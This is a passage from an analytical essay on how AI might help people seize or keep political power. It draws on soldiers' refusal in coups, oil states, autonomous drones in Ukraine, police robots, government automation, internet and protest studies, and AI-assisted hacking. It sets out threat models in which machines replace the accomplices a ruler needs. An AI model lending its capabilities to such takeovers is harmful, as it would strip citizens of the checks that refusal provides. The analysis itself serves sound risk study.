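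But rulers who lose power often still have their army's support. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data won without a large-scale defection, and 12 of the rulers in the table fell after soldiers had fired on crowds for them. Some people also refuse when it is plainly against their interests, including Xu Qinxian, who can't have thought he was joining the winning side.

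In Seoul, Yoon was unpopular and the opposition controlled the Assembly, which must have made officers more cautious. But nobody knew at midnight who would win, and the officers' doubts about Yoon's chances contributed to his failure by delaying them long enough for Assembly members to vote.

Refusal can be both a symptom and a cause of a government's collapse if each refusal makes the next one safer. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of chain reaction in 1978. Suppose ten commanders are ordered to attack a crowd. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other has, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten end up refusing, and the government falls. Now suppose the second commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two others. The first refuses alone, nobody follows, and the ruler court-martials and replaces him. The government survives,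 even though this group's opinions are almost identical to the first group's.

Real commanders can't see one another's thresholds, which helps explain why these events surprise everybody. It also means a ruler may not need machines to replace everyone unwilling, as in the example where machines did 70% of the work. Replacing the one or two units most likely to refuse first might be enough.

Rulers' precautions against coups, such as rival security forces and promotion for loyalty, can make wider refusals more likely. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) finds that security forces are more likely to defect where rulers have used a broad range of these measures. The measures leave soldiers resentful and badly prepared, so an uprising looks harder to beat. Dworschak finds that defection is less likely where governments divide their forces so that each can specialise, because specialised units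 cope better with unrest. A ruler with obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about their morale.

### Oil and the taxpayer

No ruler has yet replaced an army with machines, but the rulers of rentier states have been able to govern without relying on taxes from most of their people.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spending high, so people demand less say in government, and that it also pays for stronger security forces. Haber and Menaldo studied countries over time and found no general effect. They objected that comparisons like Ross's confuse the effects of oil with those of other differences between countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the effect appears only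 from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s.

In 2015 Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes distinguished dictatorships that gave way to democracy from those that gave way to another dictatorship. They found that oil wealth helped autocracies survive mainly by protecting them from rival autocratic groups. Military spending also rose with oil income, which suggests that the money deterred coups. If they are right, rulers used oil largely to buy their soldiers' loyalty. That would explain how oil can make a regime last longer without much affecting its chances of becoming a democracy.

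Oil also gives a small group of workers great power. In the autumn of 1978 Iran's oil workers went on strike against the shah. By the end of the year the country was producing too little oil for its own needs, and in January 1979 the shah left the country for good. His soldiers had fired on protesters, but they couldn't run the refineries. In December 2002 managers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company went on strike to force out Hugo Chávez. He kept the army's support, dismissed about 18,000 of them and found enough people to restart production, although the company lost much of its expertise. He stayed in power for another decade.

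The comparison with AI works best for revenue. Research on oil suggests that a regime might last longer if machines produced most of its country's income, though this is disputed. Andersen and Ross's point about nationalisation would also apply, because a ruler gains little independence from income that goes to a foreign company.

The comparison between oil and AI is much weaker for force, because oil states still need guards. AI might at first have the opposite effect from oil, by helping a ruler watch and punish people while the economy still needed their work. If AI could replace both workers and guards, a ruler would need far fewer accomplices than any oil state has had, so the fairly modest effects of oil don't show that such AI would have modest effects too.

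### When refusal matters most

Refusal has worked best while someone was still seizing power. Plotters need specific people to carry out specific tasks on time, so a short delay can defeat them, as it did in Seoul and in the Algiers putsch.

Inaction can also help a coup. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, tells Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a tenth of an army can carry out a coup if the other nine tenths do nothing. Stalling therefore hurts a president who needs soldiers to act, but it may help a colonel who needs most of them to stay where they are.

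Refusal is probably least effective at stopping a ruler who is still consolidating power, though the evidence is thin. A president who fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists, as Davidson describes, needs only a few willing lawyers and politicians. Nobody has to shoot anyone, so there may never be an order shocking enough for many people to refuse together. Studies of coups and uprisings mostly miss this phase, because officials who object may resign and be replaced.

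Established rulers still have to fear insiders, but Croissant and colleagues note that coups have become much rarer since the 1980s, while more autocrats have fallen to peaceful mass protests. Civilians can also refuse to cooperate, as Davidson told Filan they did under a military government in Ghana. So many parts of society turned against it that it couldn't run the country properly, and it then handed back power. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people who stopped cooperating.

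Soldiers' refusal has not reliably protected people living under established dictatorships. Armies attacked the protesters in nearly half of the 40 crises, even though all 40 involved movements that had already overwhelmed the police. Refusal protects better against a self-coup in a democracy, where officers can expect courts to judge them later. But a president planning a self-coup could weaken that protection without automating the whole army. Yoon had helicopters, a police cordon and soldiers inside the building, and he still needed a few hundred people willing to drag legislators out of a room.

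## How much of the work of soldiers, police and officials machines can now do

As of late 2026, no army or police force has publicly shown a machine that could push through a crowd, find particular legislators and carry them out alive, which is what Yoon needed done in Seoul. Machines have become much better at destroying things from a distance, though.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

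Drones do most of the killing in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that drones carry out 95% of battlefield strikes. People fly nearly all of them, but software increasingly takes over for the final approach. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a pilot at a test site outside Kyiv who picks out a moving car on a monitor, waits for the drone to lock on, and lets go of the control stick. The drone then flies itself to the car. In combat, the software flies roughly the last 500 metres, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target.

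Ukraine's defence ministry says AI-enabled drone strikes increased tenfold during 2026 (Defense Daily, *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*). The ministry also tested seven companies' guidance systems on moving vehicles. Six passed, but passing required only two hits in three attempts (RBC-Ukraine, *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель*, 2026). That hit rate is good enough for attacking armoured vehicles with cheap drones.

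Operators give some drones only an area to search. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes Ukraine's Hornet drones, which fly to a rough location more than 100 miles away and use AI to find and track military targets there. On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no radio link to their operators. One of them chose its own target, probably some propane tanks, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer inside the drone, a model that sells from $249.

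This may not have been the first such killing. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that ten Ukrainian drones found and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a 2024 test. Ukraine hasn't confirmed the claim. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that weapons able to find, select and attack targets by themselves didn't exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. The Zaporizhzhia strike alone makes that finding out of date.

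Truly autonomous systems still seem to be rare in combat. The head of one robotics company estimates that they make up at most 1% of the systems used there (Bidochko, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, 2026). The military analyst Rob Lee says automatic target recognition still produces a significant number of errors (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Recognising a conspirator is much harder than recognising a tank, because conspirators look like everybody else.

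### The people behind each robot

Ground robots have taken over a lot of dangerous work in Ukraine. They completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, or about one every 85 seconds, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most of these missions delivered supplies. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of ground-robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and only 2% are combat.

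One armed robot reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. But crews had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, according to Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A person also controlled it remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that remote control doesn't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, though it keeps the operator alive when the enemy destroys the robot.

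The enemy destroys many ground robots. One Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five a day in 2025, and the rescue of one trapped soldier used up six before a seventh reached him. People have to build the replacements, load them, repair damaged robots and restore broken video links. A robot that travels 15 kilometres over rough ground may also need an operator's attention for hours. Bidochko says each additional drone generally requires another operator.

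Patrol robots reduce the number of people a government needs only if each operator can supervise more than one robot. Suppose a government wants 2,000 robots on patrol at all hours. With one operator per robot, eight-hour shifts and a five-day week, it needs 8,400 operators, the same number of people as it would need to patrol with human officers instead. If each operator could supervise ten robots, it would need only 840. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this, and a swarm flying together is easier to supervise than robots on 200 street corners.

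Remote control could help a ruler even if it saved no labour. In Seoul, soldiers had to face the people they were supposed to remove. Remote operators could sit in another province, with supervisors behind them, where the crowd couldn't plead with them or hurt them. A ruler could also choose operators from the most loyal region. No study has measured how much this would reduce refusals, but armies already have the technology to do it.

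Robots replace soldiers on some supply routes. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports Ukraine's claim that losing these robots has forced Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff counts 3,213 since 2022. If the claim about supply runs is right, though, the robots had let Russia use fewer people for this work.

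Rulers have also granted political rights partly because they needed soldiers, and von Knebel notes that European countries passed many of their suffrage laws around major wars. Robots are nowhere near removing that need in Ukraine, which bought them because it was short of soldiers and still doesn't have enough.

### Destroying a target and holding a city

Haiti's government began attacking gangs in its capital, Port-au-Prince, in March 2025 with explosive drones that people flew remotely. The strikes killed hundreds, including children, yet the gangs still controlled most of the city at the end of the year. Drones can kill gang leaders, but they can't run checkpoints, search houses for weapons or reopen schools.

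Holding a hostile city takes a lot of people. In 1995 the RAND mathematician James Quinlivan suggested from past operations that the hardest cases needed about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents, or 60,000 for a city of three million. This is only a rough guide, since later research found no reliable threshold, but nothing in Ukraine suggests that robots could do most of those jobs. Soldiers in a city spend their time telling hostile residents from neutral ones, questioning people and guarding prisoners, and a mistake can make neutral residents hostile.

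A ruler who only wants to clear a square, and doesn't mind a massacre, might need only a few dozen loyal drone pilots, and the technology is cheap. This is probably the most dangerous capability that present-day machines give a would-be autocrat. He still wouldn't be safe, since most rulers whose armies fired on crowds in the crises that Croissant and colleagues studied lost power within a year.

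### Police robots and drones

Police mostly use robots to dispose of bombs or look inside buildings before officers enter, and have rarely used them for force. In 2016 police in Dallas used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. In 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

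Patrol robots have been less useful than their publicity suggests. New York's police put a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. It couldn't climb stairs, and officers accompanied it. Chinese cities have demonstrated humanoid and spherical robots on patrol, also with officers nearby. Neither the companies nor the police have published evidence that these robots made arrests or let a force employ fewer officers.

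Drones are already part of ordinary policing. Police in Chula Vista, California, have sent them to emergency calls since 2018, and many other American forces have copied the idea. A drone often arrives before a patrol car and sometimes shows that no car is needed, which saves officers' time. A person still flies or supervises each drone, and officers still have to make any arrests.

International law is unlikely to stop a ruler from arming such machines. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They met under a convention that covers armed conflict but not riots and similar disturbances, so even a strong agreement might not apply to a police drone over a protest.

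### Government offices

Governments now use AI to summarise documents, draft letters, answer routine questions and choose which tax returns to inspect. So far it has mostly helped officials instead of replacing them. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, a ministry of 10,000 people could do the same work with about 600 fewer. But a separate evaluation by Britain's business department found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Both trials used assistants much weaker than the AI agents of 2026.

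Letting machines make the decision itself is riskier, as Michigan found with software much simpler than today's AI. In 2013 the state introduced a system that accused people of unemployment fraud, often without an official checking the case. A later state review of about 22,000 of its automatic accusations found that 93% were wrong. Courts and journalists eventually exposed the mistakes. Even a dictatorship would care if its tax office were wrong this often about who owed money.

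In September 2025 Albania's prime minister made an AI system called Diella the minister for public procurement, to stop officials from taking bribes. The appointment changed less than it appeared to. Within months prosecutors accused senior people at the agency that had built Diella of rigging tenders.

The United States is the largest recent test of governing with fewer officials. According to the government's personnel office, about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly a tenth of the workforce. Most left voluntarily, including those who accepted an offer to resign. Members of the administration hoped AI would do some of the work. The tax agency lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of the year, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that better technology and AI could help it collect taxes.

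AI helped decide what to cut, and did so badly, but it did not do the departed officials' jobs. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in June 2025 that a programmer working for Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used AI to find unnecessary contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The software read only the first few pages of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The government also dismissed hundreds of employees at the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, then reversed most of the dismissals within days because it needed the people.

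The cuts are therefore poor evidence that AI can replace officials, but much better evidence that a president can get rid of them without replacing them. This matters for a self-coup because a leader doesn't need every office to keep working. He benefits if an inspectorate that might investigate him is left empty, and he needs working replacements only for the offices that bring in money, pay the army or keep the electricity on.

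### Why success half the time is not enough

AI agents can now finish much longer pieces of desk work than they could when the American cuts began. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then gives the tasks to AI agents. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that length was about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, or two working days, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

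A pensions office could not rely on an AI system that decided claims correctly only half the time. If it decided 10,000 claims a day, 5,000 decisions would be wrong, and officials would have to check all 10,000 to find them. Even a system with 99% accuracy would make 100 wrong decisions a day.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's chance of failing might be roughly the same in each minute of a task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing an *h*-hour task would complete a *t*-hour task with probability 0.5^(*t*/*h*). For *h* = 16, the formula gives the following results.

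| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | About 5 hours |
| 99% | About 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | Less than a minute and a half |

The formula is a simplification, and for several models it predicts longer time horizons at 80% success than METR has measured. But it shows how an agent that can do two days' work might still be unfit to do 15 minutes' work unsupervised.

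Officials make mistakes too, and an office can have a second AI agent check the first one's work. The check is less useful when both agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes. If every copy misread the same tax rule, taxpayers would soon learn to exploit the error.

It is also unclear how well METR's results apply to government. Its tasks come mostly from software, with clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a planning dispute involves missing files, people who lie and rules that contradict each other. In 2025 METR compared different kinds of work and found that agents could handle only much shorter tasks when they had to operate ordinary programs through a screen. That gap may have narrowed since.

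Evidence from OpenAI is more favourable to AI, though the company has an interest in the result. In its GDPval test, experts compare work by AI with work by professionals in 44 occupations, some of them in government. In December 2025 OpenAI said its GPT-5.2 model had matched or beaten the professionals on about 71% of tasks. The tasks came with the necessary information, and the experts judged the finished document. Officials often also have to find out what information is missing and defend their decisions to angry applicants.

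Many government tasks are short enough that AI agents can already attempt them. The agents still need to be right much more often, and someone has to give them the authority to make decisions. An autocrat could probably grant that authority sooner than a democracy could, at least in offices that don't handle his revenue.

### Workers and strikes

Employers still need most of their workers. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the same month that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. These figures suggest that AI has started to affect hiring in some occupations, but an economy is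 still far from being able to run without its workers.

The young people losing out to AI mostly do office work, such as programming and customer service, and their absence was never likely to bring down a government. Strikes are more dangerous to a ruler when they stop ports, power stations or refineries, as Iran's oil workers showed in 1978. AI has had little effect on those jobs so far. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas, and within three days employers had offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. In August 2025 some 10,000 Air Canada flight attendants defied a government order to return to work and got a deal within days.

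Both strikes took place in democracies and before the AI of 2026, so they don't prove that strikes will stay effective. Machines could weaken strikes at ports, among other places, because some container terminals in China and Europe already run with very few people on the dockside. If output hardly fell during a long strike at a port or power company, that would be good evidence that strikes had become less effective. A rise in unemployment among office workers would be weaker evidence about a ruler's safety, though it could eventually affect tax revenue.

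### What machines do now

The ratings below describe AI in late 2026. Robots that fully replace soldiers, which Forethought assumes in its coup scenarios, are still a forecast. It is also a forecast that METR's trend will continue until AI agents can run a ministry.

| Job | Late 2026 | Evidence that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a drone to a target that a person chose | Done | Cheap defences that make it miss most of the time |
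| Summarise files and draft routine letters | Done, with people checking | Audits that find the checking takes longer than the writing |
| Find and attack a target without approval | Partly done; rare and error-prone | Independent counts of attacks and mistakes |
| Carry supplies under fire | Partly done; people steer the robots | One operator running many robots for months |
| Patrol streets | Partly done; drones watch and officers respond | A force that covers the same area with far fewer people |
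| Decide tax and benefit claims | Partly done | Low error rates, confirmed by outsiders, in an office without case-by-case review |
| Produce revenue without workers | Partly done in some office jobs | A long strike at a port or power company that barely reduces output |
| Arrest people and guard prisoners | Not done | Routine arrests with no officer present |
| Hold a hostile city | Not done | An occupation in which robots replace most of the troops |
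| Run a ministry | Not done | A year of normal service after most of the staff have left |

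## Whether rulers or their opponents gain more

A ruler's opponents can also buy drones and download language models, so AI makes takeover easier only if it helps the person taking power more than it helps the people who resist. The internet is a good test case because many people expected it to favour those who resist, and economists have since measured some of its effects.

During the Arab uprisings of 2010 to 2012, admirers called the internet "liberation technology". The writer Evgeny Morozov warned in 2011 that dictators would use it for propaganda and surveillance. The internet helped the rulers' opponents at first, but dictators later used it as Morozov had warned.

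### A Russian social network

In December 2011, Russians in many cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, asked whether VK, the country's largest social network, had led more people to protest. Simply comparing cities wouldn't settle this, because a city with many young graduates might have both more VK users and more protesters.

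They avoided this problem by using a chance feature of VK's early growth. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly his fellow students. Their friends and relatives at home joined early, so VK spread faster in cities that happened to send students to the university in Durov's years than in cities that sent them a little earlier or later. Using this difference across 625 cities, they estimated that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

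In the *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023), the same economists reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities. With the correct ones, a city's distances from Moscow and Saint Petersburg became almost interchangeable, and the statistical method could no longer isolate the effect of Durov's fellow students. Replacing straight-line distances with driving distances gave effects of about 4.3 points and 18%. The true effect on the chance of a protest could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6 and 11.6 points. The need for new control variables makes the result less convincing, although other reasonable fixes gave similar answers.

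VK seems to have helped people who were already angry with the government to organise, rather than making people angrier. Support for pro-government candidates was, if anything, higher where more people used VK, though those estimates are imprecise. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where organising is harder, and protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook. News of the fraud was on both networks, but people on different networks couldn't easily make plans together.

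In a 2023 book chapter, Enikolopov and colleagues write that the protests caught the Russian government by surprise, with no time to prepare. The government did prepare afterwards, and the social network VKontakte came under friendlier control. Its founder, Pavel Durov, had refused a request from the security service to block opposition groups in 2011. By 2014 he had sold his shares and left Russia, and businessmen friendly to the Kremlin controlled the company.

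### Mobile internet and trust in government

Russia might have been unusual, so evidence from many countries is useful. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could comfortably browse the web and watch videos. They combined coverage maps for 2,232 regions in 116 countries with surveys of 840,537 people from 2008 to 2017.

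In an average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population over the decade. This lowered the share of people who had confidence in their national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. Confidence hadn't been falling before 3G arrived, and the older 2G networks, which mostly carried calls and texts, didn't reduce it.

Where governments censored the internet, 3G brought more people online but did not affect the governments' popularity. Governments lost the most popularity where they left the internet free but controlled newspapers and television.

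People in a censored country may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government, so censorship could look more effective than it is. But Guriev and colleagues point out that governments probably censor more when they are already unpopular, which would make censorship look less effective.

The internet didn't always help the defenders of democracy either. In 33 European democracies, the spread of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Among opposition parties, only populist ones gained. Most populists never attempt a takeover, but some have dismantled the limits on their power after being elected. A technology that weakens incumbents can therefore also help a would-be autocrat win office.

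### Students who could read anything

If free information is this dangerous to a ruler, software that gets people past the censors should be dangerous too. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on university students in Beijing. They randomly assigned 1,400 students either to use the ordinary censored internet or to receive a way around the censorship, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy.

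Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Nearly half never used the software, and hardly any of the others visited blocked news sites. Chen and Yang then temporarily encouraged some students to read foreign news, and many kept reading it after the encouragement stopped. According to the American Economic Association, these students became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China.

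Participants in Chen and Yang's study of censorship in China didn't pass on much of what they learned. Suppose 100,000 people read something the government wants to hide, and everyone who learns it informs 0.3 other people on average. The total will be 100,000 / (1 − 0.3), or about 143,000. If each informed 1.2 others, the news would spread until it ran out of people to reach. Chen and Yang calculated from their results that China's censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained uncensored access.

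A government therefore only needs a filter that stops people from coming across forbidden news by accident, because few will go looking for it.

### Filters, distraction and shutdowns

China blocks many foreign sites and makes domestic companies censor their users. It also tries to distract people. In 2017 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used leaked emails to estimate that the government wrote about 448 million social media posts a year. Very few of these argued with critics. Most praised the country or changed the subject, often when people might have been about to gather. Government employees seem to have written most of them, work that a language model could now do.

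Officials can also go after the people who publish. The Ideas Letter's *China's Independent Media* describes a site that checked claims about the war in Ukraine. In 2022, after nationalist bloggers reported the site, a nationwide security investigation targeted its volunteers, most of them university students, and it stopped publishing updates.

The crudest response is to switch off the internet. Egypt's government did this for five days from 28 January 2011, but the crowds kept growing and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that the shutdown helped spread the protests, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. On 4 September 2025, Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested four days later, police killed 19 of them, and the prime minister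 resigned the next day.

Governments still shut down the internet often, with 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, according to the digital-rights group Access Now. In Iran, the protests of January 2026 died down after the government cut off the internet, but security forces were also shooting people in the streets. Egypt's army had declined to fire on the crowds. Soldiers' willingness to shoot explains more of the difference in outcome between the two countries than the shutdowns do.

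A network shutdown also weakens a ruler's AI surveillance. When phones are offline, nobody can post a call to protest, but the police have far fewer messages and locations to analyse. The shutdown disrupts banks and businesses too. A ruler with good enough surveillance might prefer to leave the network on and arrest the organisers.

### More like the internet or more like broadcasting?

Like the early internet, AI is cheap and widely available. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and anyone with a decent computer can run an open model. Some open models are small enough to run offline on a phone, so an internet shutdown wouldn't stop a protester from using one to translate a leaflet or summarise a new decree.

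The most capable AI is more like broadcasting, because a government can control who provides it. Training it takes so much money, chips and electricity that only a few companies can do it, and a government can license those companies as it once licensed radio stations. China already requires approval for public chatbots. Models that people have already downloaded would be much harder to license, but they tend to be weaker.

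AI also doesn't connect opponents to one another, which seems to be how the early internet helped them most. VK brought protesters out this way. A language model makes each user more productive, but users still need a social network or messaging service to find out who else will protest, and rulers have had fifteen years to learn how to control those.

AI could, though, show people censored information they hadn't looked for, which the software in the Beijing experiment couldn't do. The students had to choose to visit a foreign news site, and few did. A student who asked an uncensored chatbot for help with an essay on modern history might learn about the Tiananmen killings. A censored chatbot could write a fluent essay that left them out, and the student might never notice. AI's effect on what people learn therefore depends heavily on which chatbot they use every day, and in China the government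 largely decides that.

### What opponents have done with AI

Activists have used AI to identify officials who hide their faces. In August 2025, *Politico* reported that volunteers working with Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, had named at least 20 American immigration officers who wore masks during arrests. They used AI to guess what the covered part of each face looked like, then searched for matching photographs online.

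Using AI to identify masked officers can easily lead people to accuse the wrong person. In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and people online used AI to "unmask" the officer in pictures. The resulting face was invented, and internet users accused at least one uninvolved man.

The government's tools are much stronger. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that immigration officers could point a phone at someone's face and compare it with a database of around 200 million images. Skinner's volunteers also had face recognition, but they had to guess what half of each face looked like and could search only what was public. The government had official photographs and could arrest the people it identified.

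Journalists have used AI to get through documents they wouldn't otherwise have had time to read. In February 2025 a US Senate committee published a list of more than 3,400 research grants it considered ideological, and ProPublica used a language model to help examine them. Reporters checked the results and found that some grants, including one about plants, had apparently been listed because they used words such as "diversity" with no ideological meaning. This kind of work could help expose an official purge while newspapers are still free to publish.

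Investigators who check videos of protests and massacres have to work out where they were filmed. In June 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat gave 25 photographs to 20 AI models and found that the best of them located the pictures better than Google's image search. These models could also help police find the person who took a photograph.

AI can also damage protesters' evidence, so a ruler who benefits from confusion doesn't need to produce misleading pictures himself. In December 2025 someone filmed a man sitting in a Tehran street in front of security forces on motorcycles. An AI-sharpened version spread widely, and government supporters cited its flaws to claim the whole scene was fake.

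These cases show that AI helps opponents gather and process information more easily. None shows AI bringing a large crowd together or persuading soldiers to disobey, the things that have most often threatened rulers. But people organising under a dictatorship have good reason to keep their methods secret, so the published examples probably come disproportionately from freer countries.

### Small groups and company leaders

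AI could help people outside government most if it let a handful of them do serious damage. A major cyber-attack used to need several specialists to find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and sort through the stolen data. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies and emergency services. In February 2026 Gambit Security, an Israeli company, said that hackers using Claude had taken about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, though some of the agencies denied any breach.

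The newest models are stronger still. In 2026 Anthropic initially kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The company gave early access to firms that run important computer systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their own flaws. This gave defenders a head start, but it also let one company decide which defenders got early access.

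A smaller group is also easier to keep secret. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 3% chance of giving it away, independently of the others. A plot with 50 members would stay secret 22% of the time, and one with five members 86% of the time. Coups have sometimes succeeded with very few troops when other forces did not intervene, so a small group that could cut army communications for one night might seem to have a real chance.

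But an attacker can disrupt a state without gaining control of it. In the spring of 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, demanded $20 million and said it intended to overthrow the government. The attack disabled tax and customs systems for weeks. The government declared an emergency, refused to pay and stayed in office, and Conti soon broke up. Even if the ministers had resigned, Costa Rica's police officers and tax inspectors would not have taken orders from the hackers.

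Disruption is more useful to someone who already has armed followers or holds office. In 2024, 190 of the 300 members of South Korea's National Assembly reached the chamber to vote down President Yoon's declaration of martial law. They needed 151 votes. If the phone network had failed and kept 40 of them away, Yoon would have had more time. An attack by outsiders can also give a ruler an excuse. In February 1933 a Dutch communist, probably acting alone, set fire to the German parliament, and Hitler's government used the fire to justify the decree that suspended civil liberties.

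The head of an AI company has much better technology than a criminal group and may have useful friends in government, but he has no police force. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when armed agents arrested him on his private plane in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison. An AI executive who challenged a ruler would be almost as easy to arrest, unless his company had already built the machines that the police and army relied on, or weapons that nobody else could match. Forethought's worry about a few people having sole access to the best AI applies to that later situation. For now, a company leader is more dangerous as the accomplice of someone in office than acting alone.

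### Seizing power and holding it

How much AI helps depends on what a person already controls.

| Who is using AI | Data on opponents | Police and soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers planning a coup | Little | Their own units | Whatever their units operate |
| A president planning a self-coup | State records, though courts may limit their use | Formal command, but uncertain obedience | Systems the state has already bought |
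| A company leader | Customers' data | None | Possibly the best AI in the country |
| A small group of hackers | What they can steal | None | Models they can rent or download |
| An established ruler | Years of state records | Most of them, often chosen for loyalty | State systems, and influence over private ones |

An established ruler has all three. He also has time to correct mistakes, which plotters lack. If his software flags the wrong people, engineers can adjust it within a month, while officers who rely on a faulty system during a coup may be in prison by the next morning. The evidence that face recognition reduced unrest in Chinese cities comes from an established government whose police could act on what the software found.

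People trying to seize power from outside the government gain less from AI than the sitting ruler, who can use it against them. The internet already helped one ruler resist a coup by letting him reach the public without the state broadcaster. On 15 July 2016, Turkish soldiers took over the broadcaster and forced a newsreader to announce that the army was in charge. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made a video call to a private television channel from a phone and asked viewers to go into the streets. Large crowds did, and the coup failed by morning. If his government had also used AI to monitor the officers' phones, it might have caught them a week earlier.

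If AI helps rulers stay in power, it protects bad rulers as well as good ones. Egorov and Sonin note that most new dictators come to power by overthrowing the previous leader. In a country that is already a dictatorship, AI could therefore make takeovers rarer by keeping the same dictator in charge for longer.

AI could make dictatorship more common by helping dictators stay in power, even if it didn't make takeovers easier. Let *s* be the chance each year that a democracy falls to a takeover, and *e* the chance each year that a dictatorship gives way to democracy. Over a long period, a country will spend *s*/(*s* + *e*) of its time as a dictatorship. If *s* is 1% and *e* is 3%, that is a quarter of the time. If AI left *s* unchanged but halved *e* to 1.5%, the share would rise to 40%, the same as if it had doubled *s* and left *e* unchanged.

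A president who attempts a self-coup has many of an established ruler's tools from the first day, but he cannot yet be sure that anyone will use them illegally for him. His opponents also still have working courts, newspapers and phones. AI is likely to help him less than it would help a ruler who has already removed those obstacles, but considerably more than it would help a colonel plotting a coup.

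The surveillance system also makes the ruler's position more attractive to his rivals. A general who overthrows him immediately takes over the records, cameras and list of suspects, and may be much harder to remove than his predecessor was.
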